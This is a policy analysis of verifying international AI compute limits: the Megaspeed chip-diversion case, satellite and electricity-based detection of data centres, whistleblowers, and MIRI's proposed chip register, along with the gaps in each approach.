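Megaspeed's contracts are worth almost three times as much as the recorded imports. Reuters obtained records of 110 internal approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion in contracts, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The records include customer deposits, loans and data centre agreements as well as equipment orders, so the difference does not measure the value of hidden chips. Two of the largest entries, a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440, amended an existing agreement with Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba.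 Adding up all the entries might therefore count the same hardware more than once.

The "systems" cost about $3.5 million each, so they are presumably full racks, which usually hold 72 chips. An analyst who took them for ordinary eight-chip servers would undercount the chips by a factor of nine.

Reuters found nothing in the records that identified who used the computing power, and no evidence that hardware had reached China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November, and Alibaba disputes the decision on Apex. Megaspeed is also under criminal investigation, but the official statement announced no charges, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

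Nvidia's sales ledger would have been misleading in the other direction. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, yet Bloomberg found that Megaspeed later imported $787 million of Nvidia chips (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*). Megaspeed also bought from the server maker Aivres, so Nvidia could sell a chip to one company and another could import it into Singapore. Belfield's proposed register would avoid this problem by tracking each chip from owner to owner.

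Anyone making an estimate would also have to confirm that the named buyer exists. New York Times reporters visited the Chinese offices of two companies that Nvidia's licence requests listed as possible installers of its chips. Dhar writes in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military* that the offices were empty and nobody there had heard of the firms. Nvidia had described the risk of diversion as low in every application.

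Checking a buyer's order against its physical data centre capacity is harder to evade than checking its paperwork. In the Supermicro case, officials argue that the Thai company that ordered the servers plainly lacked the 100 megawatts of data centre space they needed. Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres in operation, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia responds that a start-up's growth plan is not a warning sign. New companies do order equipment before their buildings are ready, but an inspector could return six months later to see whether the space exists.

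### What satellites can see

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tested how much ordinary satellite photographs reveal about two data centres already known to the public.

The first was under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The study compared images from May 2024 to November 2025 with announcements by the builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and the steel did not seem close to completion until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but the project also fell behind schedule. Khazna had promised a working data centre by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase.

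The second was Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, where the study tried to identify equipment from above. One electrical substation was about the same size as another with a published capacity of 150 megawatts, so the study inferred that it could supply roughly as much. The local utility's figures supported this estimate. Photographs from an aeroplane had earlier shown 35 gas turbines at the site, although permits were available for only 15.

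Analysts can also estimate a data centre's power from its cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity that enters the site leaves as heat. Epoch AI counted the cooling towers and chillers at Colossus and estimated 200 to 500 megawatts. The published figure of 300 megawatts falls within that range, but the range is wide. At 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and its cooling, the difference between the low and high estimates is equivalent to over 200,000 chips.

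The study concentrated on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings in cities. It also concludes that photographs are better for monitoring construction at a known site than for finding an unknown one or seeing what happens inside. Money is a lesser problem, because a government could afford the images. At the lowest commercial price, about $15 a square kilometre, one set covering all of China would cost around $140 million. Analysts would then have to distinguish the data centres from warehouses.

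A 50-megawatt site holds about 36,000 H100s, slightly more than a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP requires. So satellites stop being dependable at about the size a single site needs to reach California's threshold. They are little use for enforcing the European threshold, which a site of about 4 megawatts can reach. With Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, a site could reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days on perhaps 23 megawatts, and a developer willing to wait a year would need far less power.

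### Electricity records and people

Utilities can tell a monitoring body about much smaller sites, because they have to connect and bill every large customer. In Memphis, the utility confirmed what the satellite images suggested. But 4 megawatts is about what a medium-sized factory uses, and a country has thousands of those. Electricity records would only give the body a list of places to check, and only in states that let it see the records.

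Measuring a data centre's power use reveals little about what it is doing. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would probably be hard to tell training from other work by measurements like these if the operator is a well-resourced state. They think it could become feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code to learn what each kind of job looks like on that hardware.

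Human sources can reveal a computing site whatever its power draw. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well, and these can reveal things cameras cannot, such as a model's purpose. In a well-known case from arms control, an Iranian exile group publicly revealed in 2002 that Iran was building an enrichment plant at Natanz, which it had not declared to the IAEA. A frontier developer employs hundreds of people who might talk, but a team of five is less likely to include a whistleblower, and someone working alone has no colleagues who could report the work.

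Intelligence services can start from a tip or a suspicious payment, but they tend to be slow and share little. The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and questioned one of its executives in June 2025. It described the case publicly only in November 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, and an international body would have learned of it from news reports.

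The same article describes a source that may be more useful than any of these. Under the American export rule of 16 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide companies based in China and other restricted countries with computing power above 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s.

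| Source | Where it stops helping | Largest 100-day run at that size (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 50–100 megawatts, or 36,000–71,000 H100s | 1.2–2.5 × 10^26 |
| Electricity records | A few megawatts, or about 3,000 H100s | 10^25 |
| US licences for restricted customers abroad | About 760 H100s | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | When very few people know | No fixed limit |

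The electricity entry is a rough judgement. The licence figure depends on suppliers knowing who their customers' customers are, and the Megaspeed case gives some reason to doubt that they do.

### Registering clusters instead of developers

In November 2025, Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which proposes an agreement that would not depend on developers' reports. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which is meant to halt the development of more capable AI. Its system for tracking chips could be useful even to governments that reject that goal.

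The agreement would require owners to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, the equivalent of two ordinary servers, and to move the chips to facilities that inspectors can monitor. Inspectors would also watch chip factories so that new chips entered the register when they were made. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the European threshold, and require supervision of runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

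In their 2024 report, Scher and Lisa Thiergart had already argued for tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres. Hidden sites may be hard to find, and advances in distributed training will let developers train one model across many sites. The chip supply chain, by contrast, passes through very few companies. In the simplest version of their plan, which needs no new technology, inspectors visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Later, chips could confirm their location by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer shows that the chip is near the server, provided nobody has tampered with the chip.

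Inspectors need to know what registered chips are doing as well as where they are. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping accounts in chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 24 million chip-hours in 100 days, and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million. If inspectors can verify what the chips were doing for all but 5 million of those hours, the data centre cannot have completed such a run by itself, so inspectors do not have to examine every job.

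Another option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. In one version, each group of 128 chips would have fast links within it and very slow links to chips outside it. The chips could still answer customers' questions, which requires little traffic, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Most of the other methods in the 2024 report need years of research before they can be used.

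### Would leakage stay small?

No register would include every chip. The case for the MIRI agreement depends on a safety margin wide enough that the missed chips would not matter. A cluster of 16 H100s running all year at 40 per cent of its peak speed would perform about 2 × 10^23 operations, so it would need five years to reach the banned level. That level is 500 times below Grok 4's estimated training compute. A developer would have to exceed the limit by a very large factor to build anything more capable than existing models. The hidden stock could not grow, because inspectors would be in the chip factories.

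Scher and his colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today. They accept that advances in AI could weaken it and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

The margin depends on how many chips are missing and how concentrated they are. To match Grok 4 in 100 days, a hidden project would need about 145,000 H100-equivalents. That is 0.9 per cent of the stock in December 2025 and less than a quarter of Epoch AI's median estimate for chips smuggled into China. Missing one per cent of the stock would therefore be tolerable if thousands of owners held those chips, but a serious failure if one state held them all. The smuggled chips would enter the register only if China declared them, and nobody else has a list to check its declaration against. An agreement signed now would start from an incomplete inventory, and governments would have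 even more chips to find if they waited.

Small clusters are another weak point. About 290 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, and they could be split across 18 clusters, each just small enough to escape registration. Such a run would be illegal because the agreement covers clusters that work together over a network, but inspectors would have no list of sites to visit. Scher and Thiergart concede that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring when the opponent is a state.

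Better algorithms would also shrink the margin. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold every year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in six years could produce as capable a model as a run of 7 × 10^26 FLOP today. To prevent this, the agreement bans research into more efficient training, of the kind Barnett discusses. The ban is probably the most contested part of the agreement, because such research needs few chips and often looks like ordinary computer science, and because it would restrict what scientists may study and publish.

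A limit of 16 H100s would also cover many university departments and small companies that pose no danger, and moving their chips to monitored sites would be expensive and unpopular. A body that only wanted to know about reportable runs could set a much higher limit. A register of clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents would leave out anyone who needed more than nine months to reach 10^25 FLOP, including nearly all universities.

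### What a chip register would still miss

A register would help most with companies in states that do not participate. These states can refuse to pass on reports, but they cannot stop a chip manufacturer from recording what it ships to them. The exception is a state that makes its own chips, and China is currently the only non-participant for which this matters much.

A register that included every chip at the factory would at least set an upper limit on the computing power of military and other state projects. If a government declared the chips its companies hold but not those of its armed forces, the difference between the registered and declared totals would show roughly how many chips the armed forces could have, but not what they trained. The same is true of companies that keep their models in-house, although a very large block of chips with no customers to serve would invite questions.

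Tracking rented computing power would still require a reporting duty on data centre operators, because a register of owners would list a cluster in Malaysia under the cloud company that bought it, regardless of who rented it.

Decentralized runs would be partly visible in a register. Networks like Covenant AI's rely on servers with eight data centre chips each, which would appear if the limit were low enough. Consumer graphics cards would not appear unless governments also registered home gaming equipment. Networks of such cards have had very little computing power so far, so this gap is small.

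Except for the few who work on Cursor's scale, chip accounting misses almost everyone who modifies open-weight models, because a register could not distinguish a small fine-tuning job from the ordinary work of millions of chips. Counting chips also doesn't prevent anyone from running a dangerous model that already exists. Scher and Thiergart suggest guarding a model's weights so that they never leave a closely monitored data centre, but it is too late to do this for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
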